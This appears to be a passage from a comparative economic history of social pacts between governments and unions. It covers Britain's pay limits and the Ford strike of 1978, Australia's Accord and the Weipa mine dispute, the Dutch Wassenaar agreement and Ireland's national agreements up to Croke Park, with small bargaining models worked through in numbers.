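| 1975–76 | £6 a week | In favour, by about 2 to 1 | 12.9% in July 1976 |
| 1976–77 | About 4.5% on average | In favour, by nearly 18 to 1 | 17.7% in June 1977 |
| 1977–78 | 10% | No agreed figure | 7.4% in June 1978 |
| 1978–79 | 5% | Against | About 8% in autumn 1978 |

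Healey won the second vote by making tax cuts conditional on a low pay limit. The tax-free allowance for a married man, for example, rose by £90 a year, worth about 60 pence a week at the basic rate of 35 per cent. Healey told Parliament that employers and unions had strictly observed the £6 limit, and that even unions that had originally opposed it had accepted the majority's decision.

But in the second year, a union member whose pay rose by 4.5 per cent while prices rose by 17.7 per cent lost about 11 per cent in purchasing power, and the tax cuts made up only a little of that. The government had meanwhile borrowed from the International Monetary Fund, which required cuts in public spending. It therefore could not deliver all the social programmes it had promised, although the unions had already restrained wages.

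### Toolmakers ignore their own union

A flat increase narrows percentage differences in pay. If a labourer earned £50 a week and a skilled worker £80, the skilled worker earned 60 per cent more. After both received £6, the lead fell to 54 per cent. When Wilson announced the limit, Margaret Thatcher, then leader of the opposition, warned that workers would try to restore their differentials at all costs once it ended. Wilson agreed that leaving the policy would be difficult and called this the "re-entry" problem.

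In February 1977, before the wage restraint policy ended, about 3,000 toolmakers walked out at British Leyland, the state-owned car maker. They stayed out for a month, shut 15 factories and idled 44,000 other workers, according to TIME's *Back to Work at Leyland*. Toolmakers in the car industry had served long, low-paid apprenticeships and had usually been a moderating force in their union. Higgins (1976), writing about an earlier strike, observed that they measured their skill by the cash difference between their pay and that of production workers.

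The toolmakers wanted to negotiate separately from the rest of the workforce. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1977), the MP Hal Miller said they expected production workers to outvote them on the company's joint committee of shop stewards, the unions' workplace representatives. Their union's executive sympathised over pay but opposed separate bargaining, and they ignored its order to go back to work. The company could not settle the dispute by offering more money because it was bound by the pay limit, which the industry secretary, Eric Varley, called "absolutely sacrosanct". The rule requiring twelve months between settlements also stopped it from moving all its plants to one bargaining date, which it needed to do before it could pay the same rate for the same job everywhere.

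Swedish metalworkers also resented compressed wages, but new machines had made some of the workers more valuable. Nothing in the British dispute suggests that the toolmakers' work or their prospects elsewhere had changed much. The pact had become worth less to the toolmakers, which can break a pact as surely as a better outside option can.

The TUC had little power to restrain such groups. Its 1974 guidelines only asked a union in difficulty to inform the general council and seek its advice, whereas LO in Sweden could refuse strike support to a union that defied it. At Leyland the problem lay within the national union, which accepted the TUC's policy but could not make its own members follow it.

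### Ford pays 17 per cent

After two years the unions would not agree to another national pay limit. The government set a 10 per cent guideline on its own and wrote pay clauses into public contracts to enforce it. In Hansard (1978), the Conservative spokesman Geoffrey Howe attacked these sanctions because Parliament had never approved the limit.

Inflation kept falling, and Healey called the policy an impressive success (Healey, *1978 Statement on Inflation*, 1978). Union members had reason to disagree, since prices had risen by 63 per cent between January 1975 and mid-1978 (Review Body on Top Salaries, *Report No 10*, 1978). The government now asked for a 5 per cent limit on pay rises. On 26 July the TUC voted to reject the limit and return to free bargaining (Trades Union Congress, *Ford Motor Company strike, 1978*, 1978).

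Ford's car workers began walking out on 20 September 1978, two days before their unions made the strike official. Within days it involved 57,000 people. History Workshop's *The Ford Strike of 1978 and the ‘Winter of Discontent’* reports that Ford's pre-tax profits had risen from £121.6 million in 1976 to £264.1 million in 1977, and that its chairman had received an 80 per cent pay rise. The company offered the permitted 5 per cent, while the unions asked for 30 per cent and a 35-hour week. The strike cost Ford an estimated £10 million a day, and after nine weeks the two sides settled for 17 per cent.

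A striker could lose money in the first year and still come out ahead later. A worker who lost nine weeks' wages and then earned 17 per cent more for the other 43 weeks of the year would receive 50.3 weeks' pay at the old wage, compared with 54.6 for one who accepted 5 per cent at the start. The striker would be 4.3 weeks' pay behind after a year, but would gain 6.2 weeks' pay in every later year in which the difference lasted. Patience usually helps to sustain a pact, but here it favoured the strike because nobody could take the higher wage away afterwards.

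While Ford was negotiating, the TUC's general council considered a joint statement on inflation with the government. On 14 November it could not decide for or against the statement, according to Hansard (1978). The government had lost its bargaining partner, and all it could do was punish Ford by stopping some purchases of its vehicles and withholding future aid.

In the House of Lords debate in Hansard (1978), the Conservative Lord Carr objected that a company which had sat through a nine-week strike to defend the policy was now being fined for losing. Other employers would conclude that they should give in at once. The objection is a strong one, but it depends on how likely an employer is to win. Let *S* be the cost of a strike, *L* the extra cost of a large settlement together with any sanctions, and *q* the employer's chance of holding the line. Resisting is worthwhile only if

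*qL* > *S*.

If a strike costs 9 and a large settlement costs 15, the employer needs a 60 per cent chance of winning to make resistance worthwhile. Sanctions worth 5 raise *L* to 20 and lower the necessary chance to 45 per cent, which gives a confident employer more reason to resist. They make no difference when the workforce is almost certain to win, and Ford's defeat made many workforces seem that strong. The government had also weakened its own case by conceding nearly 15 per cent in the health service, as peers pointed out, and by admitting that it would keep its promised support for a Ford engine plant in Wales.

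In December the House of Commons voted against the sanctions by 285 to 279, after some left-wing Labour MPs abstained, and the government withdrew them. *The Ford strike, 1978* describes the Ford increase as a pace setter for workers in private firms and public services. Tanker and lorry drivers struck in January, followed by hospital staff, refuse collectors and, in Liverpool, gravediggers. About 1.5 million people joined a day of action that month. Most of these disputes ended in settlements far above 5 per cent. Labour lost the May 1979 general election to Thatcher, whose government restricted the unions instead of bargaining with them.

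### Australia's tribunal

Australia had its own wage surge in 1981 and 1982, when wages rose by about 18 per cent a year. A deep recession followed, and unemployment reached 10 per cent in 1983. The Labor Party and the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) had negotiated the Accord before Labor won the election that March. The original document's aim, as quoted in *The Accord an Assessment*, was full employment without extra inflation.

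Wages would follow consumer prices, and the unions promised to make no extra claims. In return the government offered what Australians called a social wage, meaning public services, benefits and tax cuts that raise families' living standards without raising employers' wage bills. The largest item was Medicare, a universal public health insurance scheme. Employers did not sign the Accord, but they endorsed centralised wage setting at a national summit in 1983.

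Australia also had a federal tribunal, which Britain lacked. The Conciliation and Arbitration Commission, later renamed the Industrial Relations Commission, issued awards, which are legally binding minimum terms for an industry or occupation. When it granted a national wage increase, a union's members received the increase only if the union pledged to make no extra claims. Breaking the pledge could therefore cost the union's members money, whereas the British penalties fell on the employer who had agreed to the excessive raise.

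The tribunal did not guarantee wage restraint. Chapman (1990), in *The Labour Market*, points out that it had existed for decades and had not opposed the wage surges of 1974–75 and 1981–82. Its awards were also minimums, so firms could pay more. The system needed union leaders who wanted the limits to hold and a government willing to act against unions that resisted them. The authorities stripped the militant Builders Labourers Federation of its legal registration. When airline pilots demanded a rise beyond the Accord in 1989, the government brought in the air force to help break their strike.

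Australian unions also found wage restraint easier to sustain because few could expect to stay ahead of the others for long. Under the tradition of comparative wage justice, an increase for one craft spread quickly to others, often through colleagues in the same workplace who belonged to different unions. This made inflation worse when unions competed for higher wages, but under the Accord it gave each union a reason to support a common limit.

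### Changing the terms to keep the pact

The partners revised the Accord six times. Britain's pay limit also changed every year, but after 1976 the government changed it without offering the unions terms they would accept.

| Date of agreement | How wages rose | What else the deal contained |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | In line with consumer prices | Medicare, tax cuts, price monitoring |
| 1985 | 2 points less than consumer prices | Tax cuts, retirement contributions of 3% |
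| 1987 | $10 a week, plus up to 4% for efficiency measures | End of formal indexation |
| 1988 and 1989 | Increases for unions that agreed to rewrite awards | Training, broader jobs, more tax cuts |
| 1990 and 1991 | Increasingly firm by firm, above legal minimums | Retirement contributions, tax cuts |

By 1985 the Australian dollar had fallen, forcing the first revision of the agreement. Imports became more expensive, and under the original rule wages would have risen automatically in response. Exporters would then have lost part of the advantage they gained from the weaker dollar. The unions accepted 2 points less than full indexation, and the government compensated with tax cuts and contributions to members' pensions.

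In the tax part of this exchange, a tax cut makes up for a wage rise that workers give up. Suppose a worker earns $400 a week and pays 30 cents in tax on each extra dollar. Giving up a 2 per cent rise saves the employer $8 but costs the worker only $5.60 after tax, so a tax cut of $5.60 leaves take-home pay where it would have been. The treasury bears the full $8, made up of the tax cut and the $2.40 it would have collected on the higher wage. Healey had used the same device in 1976. It works only while the budget can pay for it, and British ministers had much less room for such tax cuts after the spending cuts of that year.

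By 1987 the partners were tying pay to changes in how people worked. Many awards still divided jobs between crafts in great detail, and a worker could be forbidden to do a task that belonged to another union's members. From 1988 a union could win pay increases by helping to replace these divisions with a few broad grades linked by skill. Apple, Belchamber and Bowtell (1995), in *Micro Reform in the Australian Labour Market*, an account from the union side, explain that workers could then move up a career path by learning more. Australian unions obtained this career path within the pact, whereas Sweden's engineering employers and metalworkers had to leave their central bargain to get a similar one.

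The last major change moved bargaining to individual firms. The government and the ACTU supported this change, but the Industrial Relations Commission at first rejected the plan because it thought employers and unions were not ready. The commission accepted it in October 1991. By March 1995, about 4,200 enterprise agreements under federal law covered 1.4 million workers.

Pay rises began to vary more. Between October 1991 and March 1993, 83 per cent of manufacturing agreements provided rises of between 4 and 6 per cent a year. From April 1993 to the end of 1994 only 53 per cent did, while the share giving more than 6 per cent rose from 4 to 10 per cent. Workers who relied on the national safety net got a rise of $8 a week, which was 2.4 per cent for the lowest-paid and barely kept up with inflation. Anyone who wanted a real increase had to bargain locally, so the central agreement decided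 much less than it had in 1983.

### How much the Accord changed

Chapman reports that he and Fred Gruen tried to measure the Accord's effect over its first six years. They fitted five existing statistical models of Australian wages to data up to early 1983 and compared the forecasts with what followed. Wages under the Accord were lower on average than all five models predicted, and the difference was statistically significant in three. On a cautious reading, the Accord took about 3 percentage points a year off wage inflation and left real wages about 10 per cent lower in 1989 than they would otherwise have been. Chapman then used other researchers' estimates of how employment responds to wages to work out the effect on jobs.

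| | 1983 | 1989 | Estimate for 1989 without the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hourly earnings (1980–81 dollars) | 7.05 | 6.82 | 7.52 |
| Employment (millions) | 6.24 | 7.80 | 7.49 |
| Unemployment rate | 10.0% | 5.9% | About 8% |

The Accord thus accounts for about 310,000 jobs, a fifth of the total increase. With other estimates of how employers respond to wages, the figure ranges from 289,000 to 782,000. All these figures assume that, without the Accord, unions would have behaved as they had before 1983. Chapman acknowledges that the recession might have made them more cautious anyway. Labour's share of national income also moved much as it did in other rich countries after 1982, which suggests that some of the pressure on wages came from outside Australia. But Australian manufacturing wages fell behind the average for those countries, and the expected rebound in wages had not come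 after six years.

Inflation averaged 10.9 per cent from 1975 to 1982 and 6.4 per cent from 1984 to 1991. Days lost to disputes fell by more than half. Chapman adds that workers may have replaced some strikes with less visible bans on particular tasks.

Cheaper labour slowed productivity growth because employment grew faster than investment, leaving each worker with less equipment than they would otherwise have had. Chapman estimates that the Accord's contribution to job growth lowered the annual growth of output per hour from 2.15 to 1.9 per cent. The research available in 1990 did not find that rigid, centrally set wages had done further damage. It also did not find any measurable gain from the deals that traded pay rises for efficiency, though many of them were only two or three years old.

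### Individual contracts at Weipa

Comalco ran a bauxite mine at Weipa in the far north of Queensland. Its parent, CRA, had believed for nearly two decades that employees work best when their only loyalty is to the company. In the early 1990s Comalco offered the Weipa miners an immediate pay rise if they gave up collective bargaining and signed individual contracts. It made conditions worse for those who refused, and hired new workers only on individual contracts. By 1995 just 75 of the 440 miners still belonged to a union and worked under the collective agreement.

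The pay rise was certain, but the contracts left all later rises to the company's discretion and sent disputes to an internal procedure instead of an outside arbitrator. Miners who signed gave up future bargaining power for immediate money. Dockworkers on the American West Coast had sold their veto collectively, after seeing what the employers would pay for it. At Weipa each miner decided alone and faced a prisoner's dilemma, since signing hardly weakened the union unless many others signed too.

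On 13 October 1995 the remaining 75 went on strike for equal pay for equal work. They blocked a bridge, and then the port, from small boats. Comalco sued 49 of them and four unions for damages. Other employers could copy the offer, so the ACTU had reason to treat the dispute as more than local. Coal miners stopped work for a day in sympathy, dockers and seafarers began a five-day stoppage across the country, and the ACTU prepared a week-long strike in every mine. Prime Minister Paul Keating stepped in, and both sides accepted binding arbitration. The commission gave the strikers an 8 per cent rise, backdated to March 1994, and Comalco dropped its lawsuit.

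The commission also criticised Comalco for trying to eliminate the unions' role at the mine. Union membership there had doubled by the end of 1996, but CRA still removed unions from most of its other Australian operations. The ACTU could defeat one employer by threatening a national stoppage, but it could hardly threaten one each time a company offered an employee a contract.

### Did the Accord protect workers or weaken their unions?

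Supporters of the Accord argue that Australian workers faced a painful adjustment with or without it, and that it left them with more jobs and better public services than they would otherwise have had. Low-paid workers did relatively well because flat-rate increases and higher minimum rates favoured them. Apple and colleagues quote a joke from the time, "We exercised the restraint, they took the equity," and acknowledge that unionised workers on middle incomes bore most of the wage restraint, while high earners exercised none during the boom of the late 1980s.

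Accounts differ on how far the social wage compensated these workers. Hogan (1997), in *Wages, incomes policies and employment*, found that it had no substantial effect on the real incomes of wage and salary earners. Other accounts report that household incomes rose. These findings can both be right, because a household's income rises when a second person finds work, even if neither person's hourly wage increases. Women's labour force participation rose from 52 to 60 per cent between 1983 and 1989, so new jobs may have helped many families more than the benefits written into the Accord did.

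The critics' strongest evidence is the fall in union membership, from 51.4 per cent of employees in 1982 to 32.8 per cent in 1996. That is about 1.3 percentage points a year, compared with about 0.3 points a year over the previous three decades. The political economist Elizabeth Humphrys argues that unions which stopped fighting for wages also stopped organising workplaces, and so helped to bring about the market reforms that conservatives carried out elsewhere. This is plausible because pay rises under the Accord came from national negotiations and tribunal decisions, and non-members received them too. When bargaining moved to individual firms, many workplaces had little union organisation left to conduct it.

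But British unions also lost members in the 1980s, with no pact and a hostile government. Jobs in Australia were shifting towards part-time work and private employers, where unions have usually been weaker. Australian union leaders responded to the decline by merging more than 150 unions into about 20 large groups to prepare for bargaining by industry and by firm. The Accord probably made the decline worse by removing some of the reasons to join and to organise, though the size of this effect cannot be worked out from the membership figures. There is stronger evidence for the Accord's effect on jobs in the 1980s.

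Humphrys also rejects the idea that market reforms were inevitable, because union resistance had blocked much of what the previous conservative government wanted. That resistance might have continued, but it had not prevented the recession and 10 per cent unemployment, so the unions' alternative to the Accord was considerably worse in 1983 than it had been a few years earlier.

### Technology, trade, interest rates and elections

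New technology played little visible part in either country. Toolmakers and car workers in Britain rebelled against narrower pay differentials and falling real pay. In Australia, new ways of organising work gave firms a reason to want broader jobs and local agreements, and some of this reorganisation presumably came with new equipment. Apple and colleagues give more weight to teamwork, quality control and survival in an open economy than to equipment. Comalco's strategy at Weipa came from a view of management that long predated the dispute.

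Trade mattered more in Australia. The fall of the Australian dollar ended full wage indexation, and foreign competition strengthened the case for rewriting awards. University of Technology Sydney's *40 years on, does Australia need another Prices and Incomes Accord?* (2023) credits the Accord with preparing the workforce for globalisation. In Britain, the outside shocks came through oil prices and the pound, and they helped both to create the pay limits and to weaken them.

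Monetary conditions make it hard to judge how much either pact reduced inflation. Healey blamed part of Britain's inflation on the money supply, which grew by 23 per cent in 1972 and 28 per cent in 1973, before Labour took office. Some of the later fall in inflation would therefore have come without the unions' wage restraint. In Australia, inflation fell further in the early 1990s, when a recession pushed unemployment up again, so the Accord does not account for all of that fall.

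The clearest difference between the two countries was how secure their governments were in office. Britain's government had no secure majority by 1978 and could not get its sanctions through Parliament. Unions that held back for another year could not be sure Labour would still be in office to give them anything in return. Australian Labor won five elections in a row, so unions could reasonably accept a tax cut or a pension contribution now and expect the next one later. An eighth version of the Accord, with an inflation target of 2 to 3 per cent, was ready for the sixth election, in March 1996. Labor lost, and John Howard's government passed a law that year restricting both the unions and the commission.

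## The Netherlands and Ireland: when the government can act without a pact

In the Netherlands and Ireland, what the unions got from negotiating with the government depended in large part on what it could do without their agreement. Dutch ministers in 1982 could freeze wages by law and had recently done so. Irish ministers in 2009 could cut the pay of nurses and teachers in a budget. British ministers in 1978 were in a weaker position, because they could neither persuade the unions to accept a pay limit nor get Parliament to back penalties for employers who exceeded it.

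### Wassenaar, November 1982

Dutch industry was in a deep recession when the unions began negotiating. The economy lost 300,000 jobs between 1981 and 1983, and unemployment was rising by 10,000 a month towards a peak of 800,000. As Anton Hemerijck recounts in van Waarden and Lehmbruch's *Renegotiating the Welfare State*, the unions lost 17 per cent of their members, and nearly a quarter of those who stayed were unemployed, on benefits or retired. The central bank kept the guilder close to the German mark, so firms that had become too expensive for foreign customers could not hope for a devaluation like Sweden's.

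The government had its own reason to care about private wages. In 1974 it had tied the minimum wage and many benefits to private-sector pay, which public salaries also followed. A large wage settlement in industry therefore raised public spending automatically, and the budget deficit was heading above 10 per cent of national income. Ruud Lubbers, who led a new centre-right coalition, presented its programme on 22 November 1982. It replaced full employment as the main goal with cutting the deficit and restoring profits.

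The unions and employers reached their agreement two days later, according to CBS's *Wassenaar Agreement marks turning point for labour market*. It is named after the town where the employers' chairman, Chris van Veen, lived and where the two sides had prepared it. Wim Kok, later prime minister, led the largest union federation, the FNV.

Dutch governments had repeatedly controlled wages by law since the mid-1970s, including with a freeze in 1980. Oudenampsen and Mellink report in *Bureaucrats First* that the unions and employers signed the pact under the threat of another such measure. The employers also feared that the government would impose a shorter working week on every firm.

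The unions gave up automatic compensation for rising prices, and the employers agreed to negotiate shorter hours. Suppose a worker earns 400 guilders for a 40-hour week and prices rise by 5 per cent. Under the old contracts, pay would have risen to 420 guilders, or 10.50 an hour. If the worker instead keeps 400 guilders and works 38 hours, the employer pays almost the same hourly rate, 10.53. The worker loses nearly 5 per cent in purchasing power and gains two free hours. A firm with 20 such workers needs one more to do the same work, though it had no obligation to hire anyone.

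The agreement consisted of recommendations, which unions and employers in each industry then had to work out in detail. It recorded that the signatories kept "their own opinions and feelings" about the new government's plans. The political scientist Uwe Becker, whom Oudenampsen and Mellink cite, argues that the unions never accepted the case for wage restraint and signed because they saw no other way to share out the available work.

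### What followed for wages and jobs

Within a year, unions and employers had renewed two-thirds of all collective agreements along these lines, usually with a 5 per cent cut in annual hours. By 1985, fewer than one in ten agreements still gave full compensation for inflation. Hemerijck puts the fall in average real wages at 9 per cent, while the International Institute of Social History's *Polder Model* attributes a further fall of 4 per cent to the agreement. Labour's share of business income fell from 89 per cent in 1982 to 83.5 per cent in 1985.

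Unemployment then fell, though unevenly. The figures in van Waarden and Lehmbruch come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries:

| | 1983 | 1990 | 1996 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, Netherlands | 9.7% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| Unemployment, European Union | 9.2% | 8.1% | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| Women in paid work, Netherlands | 34.7% | 46.7% | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| Women in paid work, European Union | 42.9% | 48.7% | 50.3% | 53.1% |

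Many of the new jobs were part-time, and women took most of these. The number of people in work grew by about 26 per cent between 1983 and 1996, but average hours per employee fell by about 10 per cent, so total hours worked rose by only about 13 per cent. That was still a good result, since the number of jobs in the European Union as a whole grew by about 4 per cent over the same years.

Researchers credit Wassenaar with anything from nearly all of this to none of it, according to *The disease that became a model*. Hemerijck cites estimates that wage restraint accounts for more than 40 per cent of the jobs created over about a decade. Restraint made exports cheaper, let firms rebuild their profits before they invested, and kept labour-intensive services affordable. *Wage moderation and labour productivity*, a study from the Dutch planning bureau, also finds that wage restraint reduces unemployment,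 but advises against using it to influence productivity. Oudenampsen and Mellink point to other possible causes, including the international recovery and a mortgage-financed spending boom.

The agreement may have created few jobs, even if wage restraint created many. With 800,000 people out of work and a government ready to freeze wages, real pay would probably have fallen anyway. The agreement's contribution is the difference between negotiated and imposed restraint, which the estimates of job growth do not measure. That difference includes the shorter hours, any strikes avoided and whatever made the restraint last longer than a freeze would have.

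### Dutch bargaining after 1982

The agreement gave the government more freedom to act. With private wages under control, it announced that it would cut public salaries, the minimum wage and benefits by 3.5 per cent in January 1984. The public-sector unions responded in 1983 with one of the largest Dutch strikes since the Second World War, but they were isolated. The government also broke the automatic link between private wages and its own spending.

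*A Dutch Miracle* (1997), an influential book by Jelle Visser and Hemerijck, presented Wassenaar as the start of a new consensus. Kok didn't see it that way in 1983, when he called the social and economic consequences of the government's policy "catastrophic". *Not so Consensual after All*, by Kösters, Mellink and colleagues (2021), describes the agreement as formally recognising a shift in power, after which the unions had much less influence on public policy. The evidence from the 1980s favours this reading. The unions and employers agreed on wages, but the unions opposed most of the government's other economic policies and could do little to stop them.

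Wage restraint nevertheless continued into the late 1990s. In 1992 and 1993 the average negotiated rise exceeded inflation by half a percentage point, the only such years up to then. When the economy weakened and unemployment rose in 1993, the unions and employers reached a new agreement only after the government threatened to intervene in wages again. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf calls this bargaining in the "shadow of hierarchy", because the parties negotiate knowing that the state can impose a result if they fail.

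Ministers also had leverage because Dutch law lets the government extend a collective agreement to every firm in an industry, including firms that never signed it. This protects unions and organised employers from competitors that pay less. The director of the planning bureau criticised the practice in 1992, as did the economics minister in 1994, which gave unions and employers a reason to show that their agreements served the government's goals.

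Relations improved from about 1995, when the economy recovered and the government could offer tax cuts in return for moderate wage claims. Caloia, Parlevliet and Mastrogiacomo (2021), in *Staggered wages, unanticipated shocks and firms’ adjustments*, still describe collective bargaining as dominant in the Netherlands. But the share of working people with flexible contracts rose from about 12 per cent in 1987 to 34 per cent in 2019, according to Kösters and colleagues. Dutch bargaining thus continued after the threat of 1982 had passed, though a new threat helped it survive its next serious test.

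### When a threat takes the place of payment

Hassel regards government compensation for unions as "not vital" because tight monetary policy leaves them to choose between negotiated restraint and a harsher adjustment. How far the threat of that adjustment can replace compensation depends on how likely unions think it is and how bad it would be.

A small example, which is not Hassel's own, shows how the two combine. Let *r* be what restraint costs the union's members, *h* what a harsher adjustment would cost them, and *q* the chance, in the union's view, that the government will go through with it. The union signs if it receives compensation of at least

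*r* − *qh*.

If *r* is 5 and *h* is 8, a union that thinks the government is bluffing asks for 5 in compensation. If it sees a 50 per cent chance that the government will act alone, it settles for 1, and above 62.5 per cent it will sign without compensation. The government will offer at most *g*, the amount by which lost jobs, strikes and lost votes would make acting alone worse for it than a pact without compensation.

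Hassel mainly explains how governments raised *q*. Many joined the European Monetary System, which linked their exchange rates to the German mark and made it harder for them to devalue when wages rose too fast. Italy was a member, but the mark still gained 63.5 per cent against the lira between 1979 and 1990, so Italian unions had little to fear from large wage settlements until the early 1990s. Generous unemployment benefits also weaken the threat, by lowering *h*.

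In Britain, *g* was large. Margaret Thatcher's government tightened monetary policy in 1979 without the unions' cooperation. Wage growth and inflation did not fall to German levels until 1992, and unemployment more than doubled during the 1980s. This was partly because small bargaining units had no reason to expect their own restraint to change interest rates. Hassel concedes that the cost of acting alone gives governments a reason to negotiate even when they can do without a pact. A government that cares little about unemployment needs the unions less, so the threat to act alone is most likely to produce a pact when the unions believe it but the government would rather not carry it out.

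Wassenaar appears to fit this account well. The government paid the unions nothing, and workers largely financed the shorter hours by giving up pay. But Dutch disability insurance, which unions and employers ran together, provided compensation. It gave generous benefits to people who could not find work suited to their condition. Employers used it to remove older and less productive workers, and unions accepted this because the benefits lasted until retirement. The contribution rate was the same nationwide, so industries did not pay more for sending more workers into the scheme.

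Policymakers had designed the scheme for at most 200,000 people, but by 1990 it was paying more than 900,000 benefits. An estimated 30 to 50 per cent of the recipients were really unemployed. The unions' older members therefore lost less from wage restraint than one would conclude from the wage figures, because those who lost their jobs could live fairly comfortably on benefits paid for by the other contributors.

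The government eventually reformed the scheme despite union opposition. Nearly a million people demonstrated in 1991, but Parliament cut the benefits and ordered new medical examinations. By 1997 the government had also abolished the boards through which unions and employers ran the insurance. Here too, acting alone hurt the government, as voters blamed the Labour Party, a coalition member. The party suffered a historic defeat in 1994, although Kok still became prime minister.

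### Ireland: lower taxes for moderate pay

Irish unions received more open compensation. In the Programme for National Recovery of 1987, and in the national agreements that followed roughly every three years, unions accepted moderate pay rises and the government cut income tax. Unions and employers also gained a regular role in policy. They shared an analysis of the economy through the National Economic and Social Council, an advisory body that reported on AI in 2026. Hassel adds that the government set up new committees on labour relations.

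Baccaro (2015), in *Labor Market Adjustment in Europe*, points out that the tax cuts depended on growth. Suppose a country's workers earn 100 in total and pay 30 per cent in tax, so the government collects 30. If it cuts the rate to 28 per cent, workers keep more of their pay, and the government still collects 30 as long as total pay reaches about 107, for example because average pay rises by 3 per cent and employment by 4 per cent. If a tenth of the jobs then disappear, revenue at the lower rate falls to 27. The government has less to spend and cannot easily offer another tax cut.

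Multinational companies, many of them American and most without unions, produced much of what Ireland exported. They had little reason to break the partnership bargain, because it did not oblige them to follow the national pay terms or recognise unions, and they could still benefit from it. Income tax cuts raised their employees' take-home pay, and moderate wage rises elsewhere kept down the cost of local services. The unions' national influence therefore did not bring them members in some of the most productive workplaces.

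Around 2010, only about 20 per cent of private-sector workers belonged to a union, compared with about 80 per cent in the public sector. When the crisis came, the unions could speak most convincingly for their members who worked for the government.

### The breakdown of talks in 2009

Ireland's property boom collapsed in 2008. Real national output fell by 11 per cent between 2008 and 2010, and unemployment tripled, from 4.5 per cent in 2007 to 13.5 per cent in 2010. The government cut spending and raised taxes by a total of 20.8 billion euros, or 13 per cent of the country's output in 2010. The economist Karl Whelan estimated that this fiscal adjustment was the largest ever recorded.

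A clause in the existing national agreement allowed private firms that could not afford the agreed rises to plead inability to pay, and some froze or cut wages on that basis. The public sector had no such clause. Early in 2009 the government asked the unions to accept a special pension levy of 7.5 per cent, which worked like a pay cut. When they hesitated, it imposed the levy without their agreement.

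The unions then offered to have public employees take 12 days of unpaid leave. This would have cut annual pay by about 4.6 per cent, assuming 260 paid working days, but left salary scales unchanged. Agreement seemed close for a time, but the government's negotiators unexpectedly withdrew, and ministers cut salaries in the budget instead. Baccaro puts the average cut at 15 per cent, which probably includes the earlier levy, since the budget reduced most salaries at banded rates of 5 to 10 per cent.

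Public opinion helps explain the change of mind. Many people saw the proposal as well-protected workers demanding extra holidays when the country needed its public services. Refusing the unions could now win the government support, as agreeing with them once had. Investors also wanted quick evidence of savings, and several European governments came to treat acting alone as a sign of resolve. In terms of the example, *g* had become negative, meaning that the government preferred imposing the cuts even to a pact without compensation. The unions therefore had to offer something extra, and 12 days of leave were not enough. Their attempt to organise protests largely failed, so they had no good way to make acting alone less attractive to the government.

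### Why the government came back to the unions

The government returned to negotiations within months. In the first half of 2010 it reached the Croke Park agreement with the public-sector unions. The government promised not to cut public pay further and to reduce staff numbers only by not replacing people who left. The unions guaranteed four years of industrial peace and agreed to support changes in working practices that would raise productivity. In the private sector, unions and employers agreed to issue joint recommendations for local pay talks.

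Croke Park supports part of Hassel's argument. The unions got no tax cut or new programme, only a promise that the government would not cut pay again. But the government must have valued the unions' cooperation to give up a power it had recently used. It could cut salaries by law, but it could not as easily make employees accept new duties as colleagues left and were not replaced. About 80 per cent of the workforce was in unions, so organised resistance could have disrupted hospitals and schools even after the failed protests of 2009.

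Baccaro argues that pacts generally help governments in two ways. Unpopular reforms meet less opposition when unions have helped write them, and the people affected often know which solutions will work. The first advantage matters most to a government with a weak majority in parliament, and statistical studies have tested this pattern across many countries. Hassel also accepts that wage restraint and welfare reform can require different tactics. In Germany in 1996, strict monetary and spending policies may have helped restrain wages, but they led the unions to stop cooperating with the government on pensions.

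Spain's government both legislated alone and negotiated a pact within a year. In 2010 it cut public pay by 5 per cent on average and made it easier for firms to dismiss workers. The unions held a general strike, which did not change the law. In February 2011 they signed a pact that included a pension reform, accepting several provisions they had protested against a year earlier. In return, people whose unemployment benefits had run out received 400 euros a month. The government had set a deadline and would have legislated if the talks had failed. When unions and employers could not agree on collective bargaining rules that June, the government legislated them.

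None of this measures the value of legitimacy or labour peace, and the protection unions obtain may not extend to others. In November 2010 Ireland needed a rescue package of 85 billion euros from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund. The terms included another 15 billion euros of savings over four years and a cut of one euro, or 12 per cent, in the hourly minimum wage. The Croke Park agreement protected public employees from further pay cuts but did nothing for low-paid workers in private firms.

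### A financial shock and a technological one

A financial shock ended Irish partnership. By January 2011 the state had spent 46 billion euros, 29 per cent of a year's output, on its failing banks. The government was less able to pay for its side of the bargain, and lenders expected it to act faster. No new technology had made teachers or nurses easier to replace.

A technological shock could cause a similar breakdown if it hit public finances as hard. If machines replaced many workers and the profits went to companies that the government could not tax effectively, income tax receipts would fall, spending on benefits would rise, and ministers would have little to offer the unions. But a technology that raises output creates gains to share, whereas the Irish crisis left less to divide. If the technology spreads slowly, unions also have more time to renegotiate than they had in Ireland in 2009.

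The two governments' powers would also be less useful against such a shock. A wage freeze holds down the pay of workers who could otherwise win more, which was the Dutch government's aim, and a budget can cut public employees' pay. Neither measure can make a private firm keep workers it no longer needs or share the profit from replacing them.

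## What comparisons of many countries show

Histories of single countries tend to cover pacts that were conspicuous successes or failures, which makes it hard to tell what usually leads to a pact or what effect pacts have. Comparisons of many countries can help answer both questions, though they rely on cruder measures and seldom establish causes.

### When governments sign

*Reinterpreting social pacts*, by Emilio Colombo, Patrizio Tirelli and Jelle Visser, starts from a bargaining model in which the government does not know what kind of union it faces. A tough union always demands the most the government could concede. An ordinary union would settle for less but has a reason to pose as tough. The government can find out only by making low offers, and it loses public support each time the union rejects one.

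A simplified version shows how this leads to a pact. Suppose an accepted low offer is worth *G* = 12 to the government and a rejected one costs it *x* = 4. The offer is worth making if the chance of acceptance is at least *x*/(*G*+*x*), or 25 per cent. If the government first puts the chance of a tough union at 20 per cent, each rejection raises that figure by at least a third, and after five rejections it is at least 84 per cent. A sixth low offer would then have at most a 16 per cent chance of success, so the government concedes. If a rejection costs 12 instead of 4, the government needs a 50 per cent chance of acceptance and gives up after two rejections at most. In general, the number of low offers cannot exceed

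ln μ / ln(1−η),

where μ is the government's initial belief that the union is tough and η is the chance of acceptance it needs.

Governments that suffer more from conflict should therefore sign sooner. In this model, a patient government should hold out longer because it expects to benefit from winning for many years, even though patience helps sustain a pact that already exists. An economic crisis has an ambiguous effect, since it raises both what the government can gain from reform and what it loses in a dispute.

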